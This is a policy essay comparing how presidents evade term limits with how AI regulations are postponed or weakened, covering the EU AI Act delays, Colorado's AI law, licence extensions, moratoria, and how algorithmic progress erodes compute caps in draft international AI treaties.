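Drafters can close the most obvious gap by stating that terms served under any constitution count toward the limit, but it is hard to get such a text adopted. A Gambian draft constitution would have counted the term that President Adama Barrow was already serving, and his supporters in the National Assembly helped to defeat it in 2020. Drafters may have to let the incumbent's count restart to get a new constitution adopted at all.

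To cover a case like Togo's, a term limit would have to apply to anyone who holds the main executive power, whether as head of state or head of government. Such a limit would still apply to Gnassingbé in his new post. However, the clause would also have to survive a change of constitution, and the Togolese assembly replaced the entire constitution.

A compute rule can count all training, whoever did it and whenever it took place. On its own, this would be harsh on small companies. A business that used 0.02 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt a 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP model to legal documents would push it over the threshold. The rule could still count all the compute but make the modifier responsible only for the effects of its own changes, and have the original developer supply information about the rest. The AI Act already limits a modifier's duties in roughly this way. A final compliance date, like the one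 for public authorities, would prevent grandfathered products from being permanently exempt.

Bolivia's drafters did specify that earlier terms counted, but the Tribunal avoided applying that rule. Who interprets a limit therefore matters at least as much as its wording. A separate institution is not enough if the party under the limit controls who sits on it. In the EU, the Commission issues guidelines on when a model counts as new, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, and no AI developer appoints its judges.

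A developer could name an outside body to interpret its framework and ask it for a ruling before releasing a model. It could also borrow the contract-law rule that courts read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. The stricter reading of a safety framework would then hold until the developer published an amendment. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have decided in February that the extra safeguards were unnecessary without long-range autonomy, but it would have had to amend the framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

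## Postponing the date

Many constitutions let a president stay in office until a successor takes over, which prevents a vacancy if a recount, say, drags on past inauguration day. But a successor has to win an election, so a president who can postpone the election stays on under the same clause, without amending the constitution or arguing about which terms count. He only needs a reason why the country can't vote yet, and usually cites insecurity, cost or an unfinished voter roll. In poor or violent countries these reasons are hard to dismiss because they are often true.

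### Congo, Guinea-Bissau and South Sudan

Joseph Kabila, president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo since 2001, reached the end of his last permitted term in December 2016. The constitution forbids amending its two-term limit, which ruled out the most common method of evasion. Versteeg and colleagues expect a president in that position to leave office or look for another method.

Crisis Group's *The Reluctance of Joseph Kabila to Cede Power* dates the Congolese president's delaying tactics to 2010. In January 2015 his government tried to require a census before the next election, although the country's last census was in 1984. Dozens of people died in the riots that followed, and parliament dropped the requirement. The government then used voter registration to delay the election instead. In May 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that Kabila could stay until a successor took office.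 RANE's *Delaying Democracy in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (2016) reports that he cited problems with registration and funding, and that on 17 October the court allowed the vote to move from November 2016 to April 2018. The Congolese called the process *glissement*, or slippage.

The April date slipped too, and the country voted on 30 December 2018. Kabila did not run. Catholic bishops had brokered a deal that barred him from running, and neighbouring governments had pressed him to leave office. His chosen candidate officially came third. Félix Tshisekedi took office in January 2019, although leaked results and the Church's observers indicated that a different opposition candidate had won.

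Delay gained Kabila about 25 months, less than the full new term an amendment would have given him. Each delay lasted only until the next promised date, when he needed another excuse. Delay succeeded in all three cases that Versteeg and colleagues counted, but they defined success as staying past the limit, even briefly.

President Umaro Sissoco Embaló of Guinea-Bissau was in his first term and could run again, so the delay prolonged a term rather than evading a limit on the number of terms. He dissolved parliament in December 2023, then postponed elections scheduled for November 2024 by a year, citing money and logistics. His opponents said his five-year term ended in February 2025. Grothe and Vaughan call delay one of the "most brazen" methods and report that a Supreme Court ruling extended his mandate to September. He was still in office when the vote took place on 23 November, more than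 two months after the court's date. The army removed him three days later, before any results came out.

The army promised to restore civilian rule within about a year. It scheduled elections for 6 December 2026, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026), but on 26 November, the first anniversary of the coup, it postponed them to 26 November 2028, which would extend the transition to three years. ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports that in its decree the army blamed a lack of technical, material and financial conditions and warned that a badly prepared vote would damage public confidence. The president it had overthrown had used much the same excuse.

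South Sudan has not held a national election since it became independent in 2011, and the one set for 22 December 2026 is not going ahead. ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026) reports that the electoral commission published a new timetable on 14 November that moved polling day to 11 February 2027 without explanation. A day earlier, the commission's chairperson had told journalists that voter registration would open on the 14th at 3,161 centres. The country had already missed election dates in 2022 and 2024.

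It is less clear who gains from this delay. RFI's *South Sudan Postpones First National Elections Until February* (2026) notes that the United Nations had warned a vote could set off widespread conflict. A civil society coalition had said that a fair election was impossible in the time left. A December vote would probably have suited President Salva Kiir, because his party was holding primaries while other parties did very little, and his main rival, Riek Machar, was on trial for treason. But Kiir's own forces are fighting Machar's followers, so the government is helping to cause the insecurity that keeps it in office without an election.

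### Ukraine under martial law

Ukraine had been under martial law since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and it did not hold the presidential election due in March 2024. President Volodymyr Zelensky's five-year term would normally have ended that May. Russia's government says he has been illegitimate ever since, and Donald Trump called him "a dictator without elections" in February 2025. Most other governments, and Zelensky's main domestic rivals, accepted the delay as lawful.

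The legal text alone doesn't explain why. Ukraine's constitution expressly extends parliament's term during martial law, but not the president's. Zelensky relies on a clause under which a president serves until the next one takes office, and Kabila relied on a similar one.

The circumstances differ more. Ukraine passed the statute banning elections under martial law in 2015, four years before Zelensky came to power, and a foreign invasion triggered the ban. Parliament must regularly vote in public to renew martial law, usually for 90 days at a time. In November 2023 the leaders of the parliamentary parties, including the opposition, agreed to wait until after the war to hold elections. The constitution also prohibits amendments during martial law, so the president can't use the extra time to abolish his term limit. He was still eligible for a second term, which makes it harder to argue that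 he needed the delay to keep his job.

Each renewal also extends the terms of the legislators who vote for it, so they aren't neutral judges of whether the country can hold an election. The opposition's agreement to a delay is better evidence, because opposition parties had the most to gain from an election.

Kabila's excuse looks much worse by the same standards. He stayed in office because voter registration was slow, and his government was responsible for funding that registration. Nobody had to renew the delay every three months.

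### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU postponed one of the main start dates in its AI Act less than a week before it was due. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted the amendments on 29 June, and they appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

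| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
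| High-risk systems, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the delay. Technical standards, official guidance and the national authorities that were supposed to supervise companies were all late, and the legislators concluded that starting on time would have raised costs too much. The standards matter because the Act's requirements, such as human oversight and adequate accuracy, are general, and a standard turns them into specific tests and documents. Regulators presume that a company complies if it follows an official standard. Without one, the company has to work out for itself what will satisfy them.

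Critics replied that the institutions asking for more time had caused much of the problem. The European Commission had requested the standards in 2023 for delivery in April 2025. It also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The standards were always optional, and if they are late, the Act lets the Commission write substitute specifications. In a joint opinion that January, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the delay and suggested keeping some duties on schedule. Digital rights groups objected that people rejected by an algorithm for a job or a loan would go unprotected for longer.

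The missing standards were a real obstacle, especially for small companies without lawyers to interpret the Act. But they justify a delay only until the standards are ready, and the final law goes further. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties some months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept those dates. ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* (2026) sums this up as "Fixed Dates, No Ifs or Buts". Companies can plan around a fixed date, and the Commission can't let it slip. But even if the standards come out in early 2027, the duties won't start any sooner.

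If the standards are late again, the same argument for delay can be made in 2027. Under the preamble, the Commission should have its support measures ready in time "to avoid further delays", but the preamble is not binding.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* stresses that the EU left much of the Act unchanged, including the bans and the duties for general-purpose models, which cover the developers of the most capable systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) adds that national authorities still received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, although a country must set up its authority before anyone can use them.

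Once a legislature reopens a law to move a date, the rest of the law is open to negotiation too, and here the legislators changed more than dates. They took machinery largely out of the Act's direct scope and moved the AI requirements for it into separate machinery rules. They also weakened the duty to make staff competent in AI, so companies no longer have to ensure a particular level of knowledge. But they tightened the Act as well, by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

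### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado went further with its AI Act, one of the first broad state laws on AI, which covered systems that help make important decisions about jobs, housing or health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the law was due to take effect in February 2026, that the legislature later moved this to 30 June, and that on 14 May 2026, with less than seven weeks left, Polis signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027.

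Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) reports that the replacement removes some of the obligations on developers and on the businesses that use their systems. The original law never applied. The first postponement lasted only about five months, but it gave opponents another legislative session in which to replace the law. A president who delays an election can't abolish the term limit just by waiting, but a future rule that a company dislikes may be repealed before it applies.

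Some businesses now want more time for the replacement too. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks that duties under Colorado's detailed rules begin at least twelve months after the final version is published. The complaint resembles the European one, since Colorado will finish the rules only shortly before companies have to follow them. The attorney general's office kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objects that this statement doesn't bind the office later. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the date as 1 January.

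### Delaying a restriction and prolonging a power

Kabila kept power he should have lost, whereas the EU and Colorado delays let companies keep a freedom they already had. The companies also had to persuade a legislature to grant the extra time, because they couldn't grant it themselves.

Another difference is that inaction by the Congolese authorities kept Kabila in office, whereas inaction by the EU institutions would have let the high-risk duties start on 2 August. Supporters of the delay therefore needed a majority in Parliament and the agreement of the member states before that date. The delay took the form of an amendment, with the votes and publicity that an amendment requires.

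Europeans who object to the new dates can vote against the responsible politicians at the next election, but a president who postpones an election takes that opportunity away for as long as the delay lasts. This is why a court's refusal to allow a postponement, as in Senegal in 2024, matters so much.

### Licences that outlive their dates

A licence that continues past its expiry date is a closer match for a president who overstays, because the holder keeps a permission. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), part of the general statute on how US federal agencies work, a licence for a continuing activity stays in force if the holder submits a complete renewal application on time. It lasts until the agency makes a final decision, however long that takes.

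Indian Point 2, a nuclear reactor about 40 miles north of New York City, ran for almost five years after its 40-year licence was due to expire on 28 September 2013. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets a reactor keep running while it considers a renewal application, provided the owner applies at least five years before the licence expires. The owner, Entergy, had applied in April 2007. New York State and the environmental group Riverkeeper contested the application, and the commission stopped issuing final reactor licences for about two years after a court rejected its analysis of nuclear waste storage. It renewed the licence only in September 2018, after a settlement in which Entergy agreed to close the plant early. The reactor shut down in April 2020.

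The rule is fair to the holder, who shouldn't have to close a working business because an agency is slow. Inspections of Indian Point also continued in the meantime, and the old licence's conditions still applied. But the rule puts opponents in an awkward position, because every objection that lengthened the proceedings also lengthened the time the reactor ran without a new licence. Kabila benefited from a similar arrangement, but his government helped cause the delay, while Entergy did not control the commission.

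If Congress created licences for AI models and did not address the point, section 558(c) would presumably apply. It would matter much more than it does for reactors, because AI licences would probably be short. Five extra years on a 40-year licence is an overrun of 12.5 percent. If an AI licence lasted two years and the agency took 18 months after expiry to decide on renewal, the overrun would be 75 percent, and a model the agency finally judged too dangerous would have been in use throughout.

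A reactor also changes little while the agency deliberates, whereas a developer keeps changing its model. Running an existing model looks like a continuing activity, but training a much larger one looks more like a new project that would need its own licence. A developer could argue that its licence covers model development in general, so its lawyers would have good reason to describe the activity as broadly as possible in the first application.

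Export licences for AI chips work differently because Congress exempted export controls from section 558, so an exporter can't rely on it to keep shipping while a renewal is pending. A hard expiry date can therefore work, at least where an interruption costs the holder some sales and doesn't cut off a service that millions of people use every day.

### Moratoria that keep going

Governments can also postpone a date by extending a temporary ban. Moratoria on data centres give some idea of how officials use this power. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a large project whose developers would not name its eventual user. That summer DeKalb County, Georgia, stopped accepting applications for about 100 days so it could write zoning rules, and before the end of the year it extended the halt into June 2026. In April 2026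 Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centres until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it.

These bans are mostly about electricity, water, noise and land, and the officials behind them aren't trying to slow AI research. DeKalb's extensions still resemble a postponed election in that the county was waiting for its own work to be finished, so it controlled how soon the reason for the moratorium would disappear. But the commissioners were probably responding to worried residents, and new rules take time to write.

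The leading American case on how long such a ban can last is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2002. The agency had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe while it wrote a plan to keep the water clear. The first moratorium lasted two years and the second eight months. Landowners argued that the government had taken their land by barring all use of it during that time, and so automatically owed them compensation.

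The court rejected this by six votes to three. It held that judges must weigh the circumstances of each moratorium, including its length, its economic effect and the owners' reasonable expectations. It added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but set no maximum. In dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist counted nearly six years, because further restrictions had followed the first two. He warned that governments could avoid paying for a long ban by calling it temporary. His dispute with the majority over which periods to add together is much like the dispute over a president's earlier terms.

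A US moratorium on AI training would probably survive a similar challenge. A developer could still sell access to its existing models or rent out its chips, so it would have a harder time than the Tahoe landowners showing that it had lost all use of its property. *Tahoe-Sierra* offers developers little protection against repeated extensions of a moratorium, and any firm limit on its total length would have to come from the law that created it.

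### Making dates harder to move

The US Constitution has no clause like the one that helped Kabila. Under the Twentieth Amendment, a president's term ends at noon on 20 January whether or not the country has elected a successor. If it hasn't, the office passes temporarily to someone else in the legal line of succession. A president who blocked an election would therefore still lose the office that day. No court, legislature or electoral commission has to act for the term to end.

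Such a rule can do harm in an emergency. In Ukraine, it would have replaced the president during an invasion with someone voters had not chosen for the job. A country may reasonably allow an exception for war, and it can copy the features that made Ukraine's delay credible, such as a trigger written in advance, short renewals and a freeze on constitutional amendments. It could also require opposition votes for each renewal, which Ukraine does not do.

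Caretaker rules are another way to keep incumbents from benefiting from a delay. When the term ends without an election, a neutral official takes over with limited powers, organises the vote and may not run in it. Bangladesh used this system from 1996 to 2011, usually with a retired chief justice in charge and elections due within 90 days. It produced several competitive elections. But the caretaker government that took office in January 2007 had the army's backing and stayed for almost two years, so a caretaker also needs a firm end date. Calling a government a caretaker changes little by itself. South Sudan replaced its unity government with a "caretaker administration" in September 2026, but Kiir is still president.

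A law on AI licences could apply the same idea. While a renewal was pending, the developer could keep running the approved model but could not train or release a more capable one. The extension could also have a maximum length, perhaps six months, after which the licence would lapse unless the agency had renewed it. The developer would then want a quick decision. The agency would need enough staff to meet the deadline, or safe services would be shut down because of its backlog.

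The most useful protection for a restriction that hasn't started is a start date that doesn't depend on anyone finishing other work. The EU could have kept August 2026 and let companies follow the Act's own text, with reduced fines until the standards appeared. Colorado's attorney general is trying something similar by keeping the January date and promising lenient enforcement. Crenshaw is right that companies need more than a promise, but the state could write the leniency into its rules, as he suggests, without moving the date. Early enforcement would also show legislators which duties work.

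Even an automatic date is easy to postpone if the procedure for changing it is easy, and a simple notice was enough to extend the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. California's procedure for land-use moratoria is stricter. A city can pass an urgent temporary ban for 45 days, extend it once by ten months and 15 days, and extend it again by a year. Each step needs a four-fifths vote, and the council must publish a progress report before the ban expires. After two years the ban ends, even if the new zoning rules aren't finished. A national moratorium on AI training could use the same steps, though a fixed maximum would be riskier there, because the unfinished work might be the safety research the pause was meant to allow.

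## How a compute cap weakens without being broken

A compute cap weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less computing power. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP lets them train a better model each year even if they all obey it, just as a fixed spending limit lets people buy more when prices fall. A term limit allows the same number of years whatever else changes in the country, and each of the five ways around it requires someone to act to get around it.

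### The arithmetic

Suppose a cap of C FLOP takes effect today, and gains in algorithmic efficiency cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. After t years, a model trained at the cap is as capable as one trained with C × g^t FLOP using today's methods.

If g is 3, a fixed cap of 10^25 FLOP permits as much capability after one year as 3 × 10^25 FLOP did when the cap was set, and as much as 9 × 10^25 did after two. The rule therefore loosens unless the regulator lowers the cap. To keep the permitted capability constant, the regulator has to divide the cap by g every year, which in this example means about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two.

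This barely weakens short caps. Over six months, a g of 3 amounts to a factor of only about 1.7. It matters more for permanent thresholds such as the one in the EU AI Act, because over time more capable models fall below 10^25 FLOP and avoid the extra duties. The Act lets the Commission change the figure to account for better algorithms, but the Commission still has to decide to do so.

### Estimates of g

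For some time the usual figure was 3, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The study covered models released up to 2023. With updated data, its 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a factor of 1.6 a year with training data and model size held constant. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3, but from the falling price of running models, which may not match the fall in training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' test scores with their training compute. Its main estimate is 6, with intervals ranging from 2 to 50 across model families. Dario Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

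Anson Ho reviewed most of this evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is 10× per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×, but Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The highest recent estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* implies that the compute needed to match an existing model halves every two months.

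| Source | What it measures | g | Value of a 10^25 cap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Training, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3 | 9 × 10^25 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 | 10^27 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 60 | 3.6 × 10^28 |

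The estimates differ partly because the high ones include gains from distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation lets a developer catch up with little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute. But distillation can't take a developer much beyond the best model available to copy. The high estimates therefore matter most for a cap set far below the current frontier, where better models already exist to learn from. A cap set at the frontier would probably weaken more slowly.

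Most of these figures also rest on models from 2025 or earlier, before AI did much of the research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, which suggests that g has risen. If AI help doubled the pace of efficiency gains alone, a g of 3 would become 3 × 3 = 9.

### Gains that depend on scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that this is wrong. The 2024 estimate was that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To test how much individual innovations had contributed, they removed them one by one from a small model. Their measurements, combined with figures from other research, accounted for a gain of less than 100 times at that scale.

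Much of the rest, the team found, came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. The main one was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind current language models. In the team's experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The second method was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. When the team extrapolated to the largest runs of 2023, these two changes made up 88 percent of the gains it could account for, on a logarithmic scale.

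This matters because a cap stops runs from getting larger. If past gains came mainly from applying a few good ideas at ever greater scale, a cap would prevent most similar gains in future. A 100-fold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5 times a year, compared with 2.5 times a year for the full 22,000-fold gain. In that case, g would also depend on the size of the cap, and a low cap would weaken more slowly than a high one. But a new design as good as the transformer could still bring a large, sudden gain to everybody training just under the limit.

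The evidence for this view is thin. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Epoch AI points out that the conclusions about large runs extrapolate across five orders of magnitude, and that the experiments left out improvements in data and post-training (further training after the long first phase). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test the view.

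Ho also observes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Conditions that year were closer to those under a cap than the small experiments are, so I expect g would stay well above 1.5 if governments imposed one. A cap on training also doesn't stop developers from using more compute when they run a model, for example by letting it reason for longer before it answers.

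### The jump when a cap ends

Under a temporary cap, developers can use better training methods immediately, but they must wait until the cap ends to use cheaper chips for a larger run. If a dollar buys h times as much compute each year, a budget that initially pays for a run at the cap will pay for one h^T times as large after T years. So the longer the cap lasts, the larger the jump in run size it permits when it ends.

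The table shows two cases. In the first, budgets stay flat and chips improve by 40 percent a year, a rate chosen for illustration. In the second, developers immediately return to the earlier trend for notable models, whose training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

| Length of cap | Jump with flat budgets | Jump with a full return to trend |
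|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4.1 times |
| 3 years | 2.7 times | 69 times |
| 5 years | 5.4 times | About 1,160 times |

If a moratorium stopped all training, no model would yet have used the methods developed during it. With a g of 3, those improved methods would multiply the three-year figures by another 27, provided researchers could keep improving them without training anything large.

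People who worry about this call it an overhang, which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause makes it more likely that one or a few AIs will suddenly pull far ahead and concentrate power. Safety researchers would also spend the pause studying weaker models than the ones they would soon face, whereas without a pause they would at least see the intermediate models first.

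One reply is that technologies rarely leap forward after a halt. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for cases and concludes that there are none. The nearest it finds are land speed records and the US navy between the world wars, and neither fits well. This is only mildly reassuring, since governments have seldom halted a technology everywhere and then lifted the halt all at once.

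*Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that a pause does harm from the weaker claim that it helps less than it seems to. The weaker claim is easy to accept, but even if developers return fully to trend after the pause, they reach each level of capability no earlier than they would have without it. To show that the pause did harm, a critic has to argue that the lost experience with intermediate models outweighs whatever researchers and governments achieved in the extra time.

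The size of the jump is also in dispute. A commenter on the same post suggests that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power, assuming three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last. Nvidia has usually taken about two years to release each generation of the gaming cards in that example, so 64 is too high for three years. AI Impacts leaves open whether a laboratory would catch up with its old trend or only resume its old rate of growth. Chips, data centres and electricity all take time to obtain, but developers could order them before the cap ended.

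A regulator could also lift the cap gradually, releasing the 69-fold jump in three roughly fourfold steps, with time to test the new models in between. A commenter on the MIRI treaty proposal, in *New report*, makes the same point, that anyone able to choose a smooth restart can choose it later. This works if the regulator still has its authority when the cap is due to end. If the cap ends because governments have stopped supporting it, there will be nobody to manage the steps.

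### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt that March, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for one year from 31 October. He later extended the suspension to the end of 1959. When it ran out, he declared the United States free to resume testing but did not resume. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless the West did. France, which had not joined the moratorium, began testing the next month.

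On 31 August 1961 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume, after what the Nuclear Weapon Archive counts as 34 months without tests. The first explosion came the next day. These are the yearly totals in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 111 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
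| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 69 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 175 |

The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in four months, more than in 1957 and 1958 together. It could do this because the moratorium covered explosions but not preparation. An official American record in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* concludes that Soviet scientists had worked hard on new designs since 1958, although the heavy build-up at the northern test site probably began only in July 1961. Time's *The Atom*, written soon afterwards, reports that most experts thought the preparations had taken at least a year.

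The United States was less ready. It resumed testing two weeks later in Nevada, where worries about fallout limited it to small, mostly underground explosions. Its large atmospheric series began only in April 1962. Time reported that few people in Washington doubted the American lead had been "badly cut". Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, worried most that even a treaty would not stop the Soviet Union from preparing another series.

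During the moratorium, Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, ran experiments that released little or no nuclear energy. *Hydronuclear experiments* reports that they revealed safety problems in some existing weapons, but that engineers could make some of the necessary changes only after full testing resumed. A pause on AI training could cause the same problem if researchers found a flaw in a model and could check the repair only with a larger training run than the pause allowed.

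The burst made up for much of the lost testing. The two countries averaged 61 tests a year from 1959 to 1962, more than in 1957 but far fewer than in 1958, when the United States hurried to finish a series before the halt. However, the number of tests is a crude measure of progress. The moratorium also held past its formal end date, and it ended because one side chose to resume testing.

A developer under a compute cap could prepare in much the same way, by building data centres, collecting data and trying out designs in small runs. Even rivals that wanted the cap to last would have reason to do the same, because the best-prepared company would gain the most when it ended.

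### What draft treaties do about it

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning the development of any AI system above an agreed amount of compute. Later proposals differ on the amount. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, lists one at 10^24 FLOP and another, from the campaign group PauseAI, at 10^25. This tenfold gap equals only about two years of progress if g is 3, and one year if g is 10.

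*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, is the most detailed draft. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Existing models could receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. They set the ban below the training compute of many current models, partly to leave room for better algorithms. With a g of 3, that room shrinks by a factor of ten in about two years.

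#### Lowering the threshold

A technical body would propose changes to the threshold, and any member of an Executive Council, at first the United States and China, could veto them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body (who may serve two four-year terms) could lower the threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The draft doesn't address whether the head could then issue another emergency change.

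Scher and colleagues value requiring consensus because it prevents either government from relaxing the rules alone. But a cap that weakens through inaction needs regular tightening, and requiring consensus would also let either government block the tightening. Drafters could instead make the threshold fall every year unless both governments agree to keep it.

They would then have to choose how fast the threshold falls. After two years, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would be 2.5 × 10^23 if it halved each year, but only 10^22 if it fell tenfold each year, the level below which the draft requires no monitoring. The draft allows the technical body to test models trained under the limits to see what a given amount of compute now achieves. A yearly reduction based on those tests would be safer than one fixed in advance.

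#### Restricting research and chips

To keep g close to 1, the draft also restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it, and limits monitored training runs to approved techniques. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that the rest of the agreement would fail without these restrictions because regulators would have to monitor ever smaller computers.

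By their own numbers, this could happen quickly. The draft requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. If g were 3, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, less than one after three, and a fifteenth of one after five. Most home computers would exceed that last limit, since an H100 has only three to ten times their capacity, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). If g were 10, the limit would fall below the capacity of most home computers in a little over two years.

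Progress can also come in leaps that a yearly adjustment would miss. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a low cap would slow many of these gains, and a narrower research ban might be enough. But their experiments were so small that they are a weak basis for dropping the ban.

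To limit the part of the jump that comes from hardware, the draft restricts research into better AI chips and lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production. The stated purpose of the cap is to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

#### Duration and exit

The agreement would have no end date, so governments could not prepare for its expiry. Its members would review it every three years. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it complied, a government that had spent years preparing for a Soviet-style restart would lose the hardware it needed. Detecting hidden chips and training runs is a separate enforcement problem.

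The draft is vaguer about how the restrictions should end for everyone. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions, such as a record of solving AI alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) over several years, but leave the details open. Critics in the discussion of *New report* object that the treaty has no exit plan. An agreement without an end date still needs an exit plan, because the longer it lasts, the more held-back AI development a sudden repeal could release.

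## What stops presidents from overstaying

About three-quarters of presidents who reach their term limit don't try to stay. Some are glad to go, and others would stay if they thought they could get away with it.

### The president's bet

A president deciding whether to try compares the attempt with leaving on time. Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds, B his gain from staying, L his loss from failing, and c the cost of trying, such as the favours he has to hand out for votes. The attempt is worth making when

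p × B > (1 − p) × L + c

If c is small enough to ignore, a president with a 60 percent chance of success should try to overstay as long as his loss from failure would be less than 1.5 times his gain from success (0.6 ÷ 0.4). With a one-in-three chance, the loss has to be less than half the gain.

Presidents who try to overstay and fail don't all lose the same amount. Horacio Cartes of Paraguay gave up his amendment in 2017, served out his term and handed over to a successor from his own party. Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso lost the last year of his term and had to flee the country. What awaits presidents after they leave matters too, because a president who expects prosecution has more to gain by staying. Dixon and Landau therefore favour pensions, bodyguards and prestigious international posts for presidents who leave on time. They also suggest that prosecutors might take a peaceful handover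 into account, but warn that too much leniency would undermine the rule of law.

The observed success rates are a poor guide to p because they come only from presidents who liked their chances enough to try. Of the 60 attempts that Versteeg and colleagues counted, 40 succeeded, or 67 percent. Nobody knows what chance the presidents in the other 174 expiring terms would have had. If they had all tried, each with a one-in-five chance, they would have added about 35 successes, and the overall success rate would have been 32 percent.

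Presidents can also misjudge their chances of staying in power. Under authoritarian rule, people often claim to support the government because honesty is risky, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. The president hears the same false praise as everyone else. A small protest can then grow faster than he expected, because it shows people how many others are angry too.

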